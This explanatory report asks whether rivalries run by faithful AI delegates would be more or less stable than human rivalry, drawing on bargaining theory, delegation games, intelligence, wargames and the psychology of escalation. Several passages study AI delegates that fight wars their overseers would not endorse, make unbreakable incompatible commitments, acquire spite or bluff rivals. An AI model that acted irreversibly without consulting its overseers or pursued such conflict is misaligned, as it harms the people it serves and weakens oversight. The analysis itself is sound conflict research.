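# Is rivalry conducted through faithful AI delegates more or less stable than rivalry between humans?

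## The question and the bargaining model behind it

Most theories of war assume that people decide whether to fight. Leaders read intelligence, send envoys, make threats and order attacks. AI systems can do a growing share of this work, and a state or firm could in principle delegate nearly all of it, including estimating a rival's strength, bargaining and making decisions in a crisis. If both sides of a rivalry did so, would they fight more or less often than human decision-makers do?

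Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, claim the same strip of land. In one version, human leaders run both sides of the dispute. In the other, each government has handed the dispute to an AI system. The land and the armies are the same in both versions. Each government that delegates is a *principal*, meaning the state, firm or person on whose behalf an AI system acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the risks that arise when many AI systems interact, uses the word in the same way. Each AI system is a *faithful delegate*, meaning that it tries to do what its principal wants, though it may misjudge the facts or the rival.

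This report assumes that AI delegates stay loyal, which is a large assumption. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an early forum post, tentatively concluded that loyal AI would not make war much more likely. One reply objected that any plausible loyal system stays loyal only while its operators run it below some level of power, and that an arms race drives them past that level. That may well be right, but it is a different danger. The report sets it aside because, if loyalty can fail at any moment, there is no way to tell whether obedient systems would also be dangerous to each other.

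Nuclear strategists have never agreed on one meaning of "stability". Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists usages that range from the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first to peaceful and harmonious relations between states. The narrower usages are the useful ones here. *Crisis stability* is the degree to which a confrontation can pass without either side having reason to attack. *Arms-race stability* is the degree to which neither side has reason to build up forces because the other might. Acton ties both terms to the fear of nuclear first use, but the definitions given here are wider and cover any weapon.

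Acton also treats the two as one phenomenon on different timescales, as the Cuban case illustrates. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike the previous summer. Fear of what might happen in a future crisis then seems to have helped persuade him to station missiles in Cuba, and that deployment led to the Cuban missile crisis.

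Neither kind of stability measures how bad a war is once it starts. Suppose one crisis in ten ends in a war that destroys a fifth of what is at stake, so the average loss per crisis is 2% of the stakes. Delegates that halved the number of wars but tripled the destruction in each would raise the average loss to 3%. Cold War deterrence involved a similar trade, since it relied on the prospect of a terrible war to keep the peace. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, describes the ideal arrangement as one in which a state that had been attacked could do so much damage in return that starting a war would never make sense.

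### War as a costly lottery

Most formal work on the causes of war starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon stated in its modern form. War harms both sides, and both know this beforehand, so why don't they agree on something like the likely result without fighting?

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) models a dispute between two sides, A and B, over land worth 1. Let *x* be the share that goes to A. If the two sides fight, A wins all the land with probability *p*, and fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B.

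For example, if A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A does better than war with any share above 0.5. B does better with any share above 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. So every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. This interval, from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, is the *bargaining range*.

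Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, and *p* has dropped out. This matters a good deal for what follows. If A acquires an AI system that makes its army better and raises *p* to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9. B will do worse at the table, but there is as much room for a deal as before. If AI makes fighting cheap, on the other hand, so that each side loses only 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.62. (Fearon's costs are relative to the value of the prize, so a more precious strip of land has the same effect as cheaper weapons.)

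The result rests on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly; neither side is risk-seeking; and the parties can divide the prize finely. When both sides have complete information, the simplest version of the game ends in peace even if one side has all the initiative. A chooses how much to seize, and B can only fight or give way. A's best move is to take just under 0.7 and stop, though this is hardly fair to B.

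### How a deal can still fail

Something must therefore get in the way of the bargain, and the first candidate is *private information*, meaning facts that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Private information blocks a bargain only if the side holding it also has a reason to misrepresent it, since otherwise B could tell A what it would fight for. B does have such a reason, because it benefits from claiming it would fight even when it would not. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A side that cannot tell resolve from bluster may judge it best to demand a lot and accept some chance of war.

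A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This typically happens when the balance of power is about to shift or when attacking first would bring a large advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this problem as a game between states competing over powerful AI. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage. Its rival does not know whether that state would abuse the advantage, and must choose whether to attack while it still can.

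Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks scholars have relied too heavily on private information to explain war, partly because it explains long wars poorly. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Long wars between states are rarer but among the most destructive. If Powell is right, AI delegates that informed each side about the other might prevent many wars but do little about some of the worst.

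The third obstacle is an *indivisible stake*, a prize that the parties cannot or will not split. Fearon considers this explanation logically possible but weak in practice, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. Powell argues that it is actually a commitment problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for a holy site, and A has a 0.6 chance of winning. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, while war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer the draw. A peaceful bargain therefore exists, but it fails because the loser of the draw has no reason to hand over the site.

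These explanations all concern rational actors, and Fearon leaves irrational ones aside on purpose. For a comparison between people and machines they have to come back in, as a fourth cause: *errors of judgement*. Suppose A correctly believes that it would win with probability 0.6, while B, wrongly, puts its own chance at 0.7. A will refuse anything below 0.5 and B anything below 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, and there is only 1 to share. In general, if B puts its own chance of winning at *r*, no deal looks acceptable to both once

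*p* + *r* − 1 > *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is the two rivals' combined over-optimism, and the right side is their combined cost of war. If war costs each rival 0.1, they can still find a deal with a combined over-optimism of up to 0.2. If the cost falls to 0.02 each, anything above 0.04 rules out a deal.

Fearon identifies two sources of such disagreement that do not involve secrets. One is emotion, as when leaders come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric. The other is the difficulty of the estimate, which can lead competent analysts with the same facts to different answers. An AI delegate might plausibly be free of emotion and still find the estimate difficult. Acton's criticism of Cold War models supports this. Their builders concentrated on missile accuracy and silo hardness and left out emotion, bad advice and misperception, which they could not count.

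None of the four causes makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war happened is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Human and delegated rivalry should therefore be compared by how often they lead to war over many crises, since a single war or narrow escape between delegates would provide very little evidence about which is more stable.

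### What a faithful copy changes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) provides a way to specify what delegation adds to the bargaining model. In a *delegation game*, AI agents choose all the actions, and each combination of actions yields one set of payoffs for the agents (the agent game) and another for their principals, the people they serve (the principal game). Delegation can fail through a lack of control, where an agent does not act as its principal would like, or through a lack of cooperation, where the agents serve their principals well but work badly together.

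If each delegate has the same ranking of outcomes, knowledge and options as its principal, the delegates play the same game their principals would have played. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and every equilibrium among the principals is also an equilibrium among the delegates. A game can have several equilibria, so the delegates must also choose among them as their principals would. If they do, they will fight whenever the human leaders would have fought, so faithfulness alone does not make peace more likely.

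Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions each can waste nearly everything the principals could have had. An arms race with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. If both states hold back, each gets 0.99. If both arm, each gets 0.01. If only one arms, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by arming whatever its rival does, so two flawless delegates both arm, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of 0.99.

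The same framework gives a limit on the damage. In general the principals' loss depends on how far the agents' preferences stray from theirs, on how often the agents err and on how well the agents cooperate. When the delegates copy their principals' payoffs exactly and never err, the first two terms vanish and the average loss is at most

(1 − *CC*)(*w*<sub>★</sub> − *w*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *w*<sub>★</sub> is the best average payoff the game allows, *w*<sub>0</sub> is the average payoff in its worst equilibrium, and *CC*, for "collective capabilities", is the fraction of the gap between them that the agents close. In the arms race above, the gap is 0.98, so the delegates' loss falls from 0.98 when *CC* = 0 to zero when *CC* = 1.

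The formula does not specify how anyone closes the gap. Sourbut and colleagues built the measure to count commitments, communication, norms and institutions alike, so the result is general but offers no forecast about a particular crisis. Their experiments confirmed that principals do better as each measure rises, but they used randomly generated games, most of them small, which are very different from a border dispute. Many games are far less sensitive to error than others, but in some, arbitrarily small departures from perfect play move everyone from the best outcome to nearly the worst, so even a very good delegate is not always good enough.

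So any difference between human and delegated rivalry must come from something the delegate does not copy. The delegate may have better or worse information, or be more skilled at finding a deal and avoiding errors. It may act faster, which speeds up both offers and attacks. It may be able to make binding commitments that a human government cannot. Delegation may also change who bears the losses from fighting.

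Leaders who order a war often enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Fearon sets this possibility aside as well, though he calls it very important in practice. In the numerical example, suppose the war still costs each country 0.1 but each leader feels only 0.02 of it. The leaders then bargain within the narrow range of 0.58 to 0.62. Delegates could narrow or widen this range. Machines that replace soldiers lower the cost a leader feels, but a delegate that takes its principal to be the whole country might count costs that a human leader would ignore.

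When two rivals' interests are purely opposed, improving both sides' information equally helps neither. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes two rivals who search for a treasure hidden in one of two places. Without help, each can expect half of it. If an AI adviser tells only one of them where to look, that player's expected share rises to three quarters, but if it tells both, each is back to half. A and B's interests are not purely opposed, because war would destroy 0.2 that they could otherwise share. Better information on both sides could therefore help both of them, while better information on one side mostly changes how they divide the total.

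### Wars that the overseers would not endorse

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that loyal and very capable delegates can still end up in wars that their own principals would reject. They make this argument in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of three posts from 2022 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between advanced AI systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

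The first half of the argument is that capability does not guarantee peace. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post of the series, starts from Fearon's causes and adds miscoordination. The worrying form of miscoordination is *incompatible commitments*. Suppose A's delegate binds itself to accept no less than 0.65 of the land, and B's delegate, before it learns of this, binds itself to accept no less than 0.4. Each side would rather grant the other's demand than fight, but the demands add up to 1.05 and neither delegate can back down. The ability to make unbreakable promises, which ought to solve commitment problems, causes this war.

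Preferences can make things worse without being the whole cause. Spite is one example. If B counted every unit that A gains as half a unit lost, it would reject any split that gave A more than about 0.63, where before it would have gone up to 0.7. A system might pick up something like spite if its developers trained it by ranking it against opponents, since harming the opponent then helps its score. (A delegate with spite that its principal does not share would no longer be faithful in the full sense.)

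Clifton considers the reply that advanced AI systems might avoid conflict by letting rivals inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor whose only goal is to carry out a treaty. They might still fight, perhaps because designing a transparent system takes time and the side that stops to do it falls behind. Rivals might also be able to start a destructive war before they can prove anything to each other, and there may be limits on how far anyone can verify what a very complex system would do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that agents with a shared goal should coordinate better as AI improves, whereas agents with different goals may reach worse outcomes, because the tension comes from the goals themselves.

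*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) addresses the second half of the argument, which concerns loyalty. *Intent alignment* means that a system tries to do what its overseers want, which is nearly the definition of a faithful delegate. A conflict is *unendorsed* if it results from decisions that none of the human principals would approve after proper reflection. Intent-aligned systems can enter such a conflict only if they lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their principals want in matters of conflict, such as how bad a given war would be or how to approach a hard bargain. They must also fail to discover this by asking.

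The main reason for doubt is that a system trying to do what its overseer wants should check with the overseer before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a war. Clifton and colleagues see three ways this check could fail. Under competitive pressure, the delegates' builders may have locked themselves early into a design that cannot disclose information or make commitments when needed. Long dealings with the AI may have distorted the overseers' judgement, so that they approve what they would once have refused. Or a catastrophe may have left no overseer able to answer.

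The argument shows that such wars are possible, but it does not settle how likely or how large they would be. The series predicts that most disagreement will be about those two questions, and it contains no experiments. In a dispute that unfolds over weeks, with governments intact, a delegate that checks with its principal before acting would probably catch most misunderstandings about what the principal wants.

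Consulting its principal does much less to help a delegate deal with a rival. In the arms race above, if each delegate asked its government whether to arm, both governments would say yes. Each government approves of its own part in the build-up, so strictly speaking the build-up is not unendorsed. The wars that Clifton and colleagues have in mind are therefore only some of the wars that faithful delegates could fight. Delegates could also go to war after they had all consulted their principals, and every principal had understood the question and approved.

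## Private information: better intelligence and capabilities that cannot be seen

### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A puts its chance of winning the border war at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. Each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting. The gap of 0.25 between their estimates exceeds their combined loss of 0.2, so no deal looks acceptable to both. This situation is called *mutual optimism*. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose work Fearon discusses, thought wars usually begin this way.

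Delegates could close some of the gap just by being better analysts. Two fully rational sides with the same evidence ought to reach the same estimate. If better analysis brought A's estimate down to 0.65, the gap would shrink to 0.15 and any share for A between 0.55 and 0.6 would suit both. The delegates don't even need to be right. If both put A's chance at 0.75 when it is really 0.5, they can still agree to give A between 0.65 and 0.85, which is a bad deal for B but avoids a war. Delegates built on similar models might well share their mistakes in this way. (Delegates that each overrate their own principal's chances would widen the gap instead.)

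Analysis does much less to resolve disagreement when the two sides hold different evidence. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders and most European observers were almost certain that Russia would beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance, provided it attacked at once. Japanese leaders had clear intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region and knew how much their own army had improved over the previous decade. As Fearon explains, Japan could not correct the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

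A very rational Russian delegate might have treated Japan's willingness to fight as evidence that Japan knew something Russia did not. That inference is only as reliable as the delegate's ability to tell real confidence from a bluff.

### Why well-calibrated rivals still fight

A delegate is *well calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. Such a delegate is unlikely to get into a war through overconfidence, but it may still knowingly risk one.

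Let both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, and let war cost A 0.1, so that fighting is worth 0.5 to A. A does not know how much B minds fighting. War costs B 0.05 if B is tough and 0.25 if B is weak. A tough B will let A have up to 0.65 of the land, and a weak B up to 0.85. So A can demand 0.65 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.85 and get it only if B is weak. If *q* is the probability that B is weak, the larger demand is the better bet when

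0.85*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.65,

which means when *q* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At *q* = 0.5 A makes the larger demand, and war follows half the time. Neither side has misjudged anything.

Suppose A's delegate has an intelligence source that identifies B's type correctly 80% of the time. After a report that B is weak, the probability that B is weak rises to 0.8 and A demands 0.85. After a report that B is tough, that probability falls to 0.2 and A settles for 0.65. War breaks out only when B is tough and the source wrongly reports that B is weak, which happens in 10% of crises, compared with 50% without the source.

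But suppose *q* had started at 0.4. Without the source, A would have made the safe demand and there would have been no war. With the source, a report of weakness raises the probability that B is weak to about 0.73, so A makes the larger demand. In 12% of crises, A makes that demand of a tough B and has to fight.

| Accuracy of A's source | Chance of war if *q* = 0.5 | Chance of war if *q* = 0.4 |
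|---|---|---|
| No source | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 12% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, poor intelligence is the most dangerous kind because it is just good enough to lead a cautious state to gamble. Near-perfect intelligence makes war rare in both columns. Rivals who adopt AI may therefore go through a period when their intelligence is better than before but their crises are more dangerous, at least if they had previously been cautious.

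A's delegate, being faithful, has no reason to ignore the source. At *q* = 0.4 and 80% accuracy, A's expected payoff rises from 0.65 to about 0.70, while B's falls from 0.35 to about 0.29. The wars destroy the remaining 0.02 or so, and most of A's gain comes from B's share.

*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) finds something similar when B's secret is its strength. B knows A's true chance of winning, A considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. If war costs each side 0.1, A demands 0.9 of the prize and the chance of war is 80%. If A first gets a single piece of bad news, such as a lost skirmish, it demands only 0.7. But A now has more reason to think that B is strong, and the chance of war as A sees it rises to 84%, even though A is less uncertain than before. Good news lowers the chance to about 67%, so in this example news still helps on average.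 With enough news the risk eventually disappears, but before then, in some cases, even a long run of signals will almost certainly leave war more likely than no signals would.

The historical evidence is a little more encouraging. *A Spy in the Fold*, a doctoral dissertation, analyses the text of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for US presidents, from 1961 to 1973. High-grade intelligence was associated with a fall of 7.5 to 14 percentage points in the likelihood of crisis events. The data come from one country in one period, and the places that American intelligence covered well may have differed from the rest in other ways. Fey cites two further studies. One found little sign that information from battles helps to end wars, while the other found preliminary support for the idea that less uncertainty about military strength means less conflict. These mixed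 results are about what one would expect if information can make conflict either more or less likely.

### Why B cannot just tell the truth

In the example with tough and weak types, a weak B keeps 0.35 of the land if it passes for tough and 0.15 if it admits to being weak. B therefore has a reason to bluff, and A will learn nothing from a claim to be tough. Handing B's diplomacy to a faithful delegate doesn't change this, because a delegate loyal to B will bluff when bluffing benefits B.

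Actions can be more convincing than words. B might mobilise its troops, or make a public promise that would hurt its leaders politically if they broke it. Fearon points out that such a signal is informative only if a less determined state might prefer not to send it. Actions that create a real risk of war easily meet this condition, so a state may have to run that risk to prove it is serious.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied whether a better-designed negotiation could bring out the truth with less loss in a simple sale. A seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range of values it might have for the other. If the two ranges overlap, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money.

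Private information can prevent agreement because each side gains by exaggerating. In one bargaining game, a buyer and a seller name prices at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. Each knows only their own value for the object, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In equilibrium, a seller who values the object at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48. They don't trade, although any price between 0.5 and 0.6 would have made both better off.

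Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other voluntary procedure does better in this case. Even so, a sale goes through only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the total possible gain.

The proof uses the *revelation principle* to cover every procedure, including those not yet invented. If each side privately tells a broker its true value, and the broker plays the original game as that side would have, the result is the same. Anyone with a reason to lie to the broker would also have had a reason to play the original game differently, so in equilibrium nobody lies. Honest reports to a broker can therefore achieve whatever any other procedure can, so the proof only needs to consider those.

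This broker is very nearly a faithful delegate. Faster or cleverer negotiators would therefore face the same limit, because it comes from what their principals want and know. However, the theorem requires a continuous range of possible values. If each side has only two possible values, a fixed price is sometimes enough to produce every worthwhile sale.

Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, restates the theorem as a result about trades whose gains are uncertain. Rivals on the brink of war, by contrast, know that there is something to gain from a settlement, because war always causes losses. This should make agreement easier. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, adapt the analysis to this situation. They also let either side reject any settlement and fight, since no court can hold a state to its agreements.

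If the only thing each side hides is how much it minds fighting, peace is possible. In the earlier example, an arbitrator could propose 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and both a tough B and a weak B would accept. The tough B would then get no more than the weak one. Fey and Ramsay prove that this is true on average of any procedure that always prevents fighting, because otherwise the less determined would imitate the more determined. A must also be willing to use an arbitrator, even though it could safely get 0.65 by making the demand itself.

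Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose the strongest possible A expects to win with probability 0.75, while the strongest possible B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. If peace were certain, a weaker A or B could imitate the strongest one at no risk. Every A would then have to get at least 0.65, the least the strongest A would accept, and every B at least 0.4, the least the strongest B would accept. These shares add up to 1.05, but there is only 1 to divide. So every procedure that both sides are free to reject leaves some chance of war, unless an outside power adds at least 0.05 to the total. It therefore matters a good deal whether AI mainly hides how much states mind fighting or how strong they are.

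### Capabilities that lose their value when shown

States have reasons to create this kind of uncertainty on purpose. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, invest in their armed forces and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other guessing about how much it invested, even though this creates a risk of war. If this is right, AI delegates that are good at finding secrets will face delegates that are good at keeping them, and it is hard to say which will gain more.

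In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) argues that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly and with little loss to themselves. In a dissertation, Lindsey (2016) also argues that states will often fail to disclose information about themselves or to gather it about their opponents. These claims are compatible, because a state that can prove its strength with little loss may still prefer not to.

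The preference for secrecy is strongest when a capability stops working once the rival knows about it. Suppose A has secretly found a way into B's military networks, and this raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.85. A wants at least 0.75 of the land. B still believes that A's chance is 0.6 and will concede no more than 0.7, so they fight. A can't get a better settlement by demonstrating its advantage instead of using it in a war, because B would then repair its networks and A's chance would drop back to 0.6.

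*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) examines a particularly dangerous case of hidden capabilities, in which one nuclear power attacks another's nuclear command systems during a crisis. States can usually advertise their nuclear weapons, which reduces the danger that a rival will misjudge them. They generally have to hide their cyber tools, because a rival that learns of one can patch the weakness it exploits. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore think offensive cyber operations are more useful when carried out than when threatened, while nuclear weapons are more useful as threats. A state whose nuclear command has been secretly disabled may stand firm in a crisis because it still believes its deterrent works.

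Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies the usual view that states have few incentives to reveal such capabilities. A rival cannot be impressed by a capability it does not know about, so a state that keeps one secret gives up some political benefit. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the rival can counter it. If A had a second way into B's networks, for instance, it could reveal the first and still have the other. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes similar choices about what to reveal and when, including the cases of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft.

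How AI fares on these two conditions probably depends on the use. A state could demonstrate an AI system that plans supply routes well without giving much away. It could not demonstrate a system that finds flaws in a rival's software so freely, unless it expected to keep finding new flaws faster than the rival could repair them. (Delegates able to read each other's code might also disclose a capability on condition that the rival does the same.)

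### Strength that is hard to measure

Satellites can count missile silos and warships. They can also photograph a data centre, but the images don't show what the models running inside can do, and a software update can change those abilities overnight with no visible change to the building.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists reasons why AI strength is unusually difficult to estimate. The paper is about war between humans and AI systems, but several of the reasons also apply to two states with AI delegates. Researchers measure AI mostly with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Nobody can see in detail how the systems reach their decisions, and they may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those their developers tested. There is also little record of past wars to learn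 from.

Goldstein gives three reasons to doubt that two sides will arrive at similar estimates of AI strength just because it is equally hard for everyone to estimate. Humans and AI systems may analyse the same data in very different ways, humans may be overconfident, and bluffing may work better when there is so much uncertainty. The first two reasons depend on one side being human and the other an AI, so only the third clearly applies between two AI delegates.

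The optimist's reply is therefore stronger for rival delegates than for humans facing AI. If A's own engineers have no idea how well its system would perform in a war, A and B are equally ignorant and can bargain over the same rough estimate. The danger comes from what only A knows, which includes its private test results, the results of its own exercises and the changes it has made since B last saw the system. It is hard to judge from outside how much more A knows than B, and the gap will probably vary a lot between systems.

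Intentions may also become harder to read. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* notes that President Kennedy's main question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, rather than how many missiles it had. The essay argues, without measuring the effect, that if software makes more of the decisions, a rival may not be able to tell whether an alarming move reflects what the leaders want or a badly specified goal. A faithful delegate tries to do what its leaders want, so its moves should indicate their intentions better than an unreliable system's would. But the rival would need to know that the delegate is faithful, which is also private information.

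*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held in early 2023 to test what happens when a state does not know how capable its rival's AI is. The 29 players all had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green, a fictional nuclear power whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group was told the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. Without telling the players, the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever Green did.

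In the first round, players picked three responses to a crisis from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple carried out limited strikes on Orange that also killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries with conventional weapons, hitting targets including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The two groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military responses, the average severity of those responses, which parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

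The two groups did differ in how hard they hit back in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. Those who did not know chose a stronger conventional attack, which they defended as escalating to de-escalate. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, where 60% of the uninformed group's choices were of medium severity, compared with 36% of the informed group's. The uninformed players seemed to be testing what Purple could do.

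This fits the theory, in which uncertainty about strength is the more dangerous kind, but the evidence is weak. With so few players, the games could easily have missed real differences, and the one significant result among half a dozen comparisons may be due to chance. CSIS takes the lack of differences in the first round as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the design can't really support that conclusion because neither group faced a rival without AI. The players were also people choosing responses for a human government, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI delegates would probe an unknown rival in the same way.

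During the games, players who did not know what Purple's AI could do wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to find out. Some worried that Purple would feel pressure to deploy its own forces in response, but the group decided the information was worth the risk.

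## Whether removing human emotion reduces miscalculation

Better intelligence does little good if whoever receives it misreads it, and psychologists have spent decades documenting how people misread rivals. Removing emotion would not necessarily remove bias, though, and some emotions may prevent wars. Both points weaken the usual case for AI delegates as peacemakers, which is that human leaders misjudge crises because of bias and emotion, so delegates that feel no fear, pride or anger will misjudge them less often.

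### Biases that favour hawks

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) examined how each known error of human judgement would push a leader in a conflict. Nearly all pushed towards "hawkish" choices, which are more suspicious and aggressive than an objective observer would think right. For example, people overrate their own abilities and prospects, and two rivals who do this will have the mutual optimism described earlier.

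People also mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. In a classroom experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and cash valued it at $3.50. At that ratio, a treaty under which A and B each scrap a tenth of their weapons looks bad to both, because each feels its own cut about twice as strongly as its rival's. People gamble when every option is bad. Most would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, though the average loss is the same. A government that is losing a war faces a similar choice between accepting a certain loss and fighting on at the risk of a larger one.

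Other biases distort how each side sees the other. In an early experiment, people who read essays for or against Fidel Castro inferred the writers' views from the essays, even when they knew that the writers had not chosen which side to argue. Leaders who reason this way attribute a rival's threats to its character but see its concessions as forced by circumstances, so both seem to support a hawkish policy. Leaders also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. When American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border in the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China could see that they meant it no harm. China intervened, as it had warned it would.

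Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and war in 2006. People from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, led fictional countries through a six-round wargame in which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They played for money, and more than one strategy could win. Before the game, they ranked themselves against the other players. Most were overconfident, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially so, although this link was statistically significant only among men. The experiment measured confidence without altering it, so some other trait could explain both the confidence and the attacks.

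Officials are no less overconfident than the public. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 probability judgements from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from NATO countries and their partners. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. If officials on both sides of the border dispute were this wrong about their chances of winning, their combined over-optimism would easily exceed 0.2, the most that still leaves room for a deal.

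But these were quick survey answers, given without an intelligence agency's usual checks. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found the analysts too cautious. Two minutes of training also made Friedman's officials significantly less overconfident, so an AI delegate should be compared with a well-trained human staff. Kahneman and Renshon offer their list as hypotheses, drawn from experiments that mostly had nothing to do with conflict. They also concede that European politicians in the 1930s should have been more suspicious of Hitler.

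Almost none of these errors require strong emotion. In one computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining the other players' motives became more suspicious of them. A machine that reasons at length about a rival could plausibly make the same mistake without emotion.

### Fear and revulsion

Fear can start a fight as well as prevent one. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes the *pre-emptive strike game*, which psychologists use to study this. Two players start with 1,500 yen each, and each has a button. The first to press loses 100 yen, but the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. If nobody presses, both keep all their money, so the only reasons to attack are spite and fear that the other player will attack.

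Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, found that attacks were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected the most attacks from people who faced a group, since earlier research suggested that groups are more frightening than individuals. Fear of the opponent's numbers therefore can't fully explain the attacks.

A calm delegate might still attack. A player that presses at once keeps 1,400 yen. A player that waits can expect 1,500 yen minus 1,000 times the chance that the other presses. A delegate that cared only about its principal's money would therefore attack as soon as it put that chance above 10%. An anxious person might overestimate the chance, an error the delegate could avoid. But a person might also hesitate at 15% because they were reluctant to hurt someone who had done nothing yet.

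Revulsion at mass killing is a weaker restraint than it ought to be because of *psychic numbing*, the failure of feeling to keep up with the number of victims. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could keep fighting and win, or could end sooner by destroying a city with a nuclear weapon. The strike had 31.6% support when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill 2 million.

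When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using some nuclear weapon rose to 40% because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. The full study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), also found that even people opposed to nuclear weapons become more accepting of them as the expected deaths of American troops rise.

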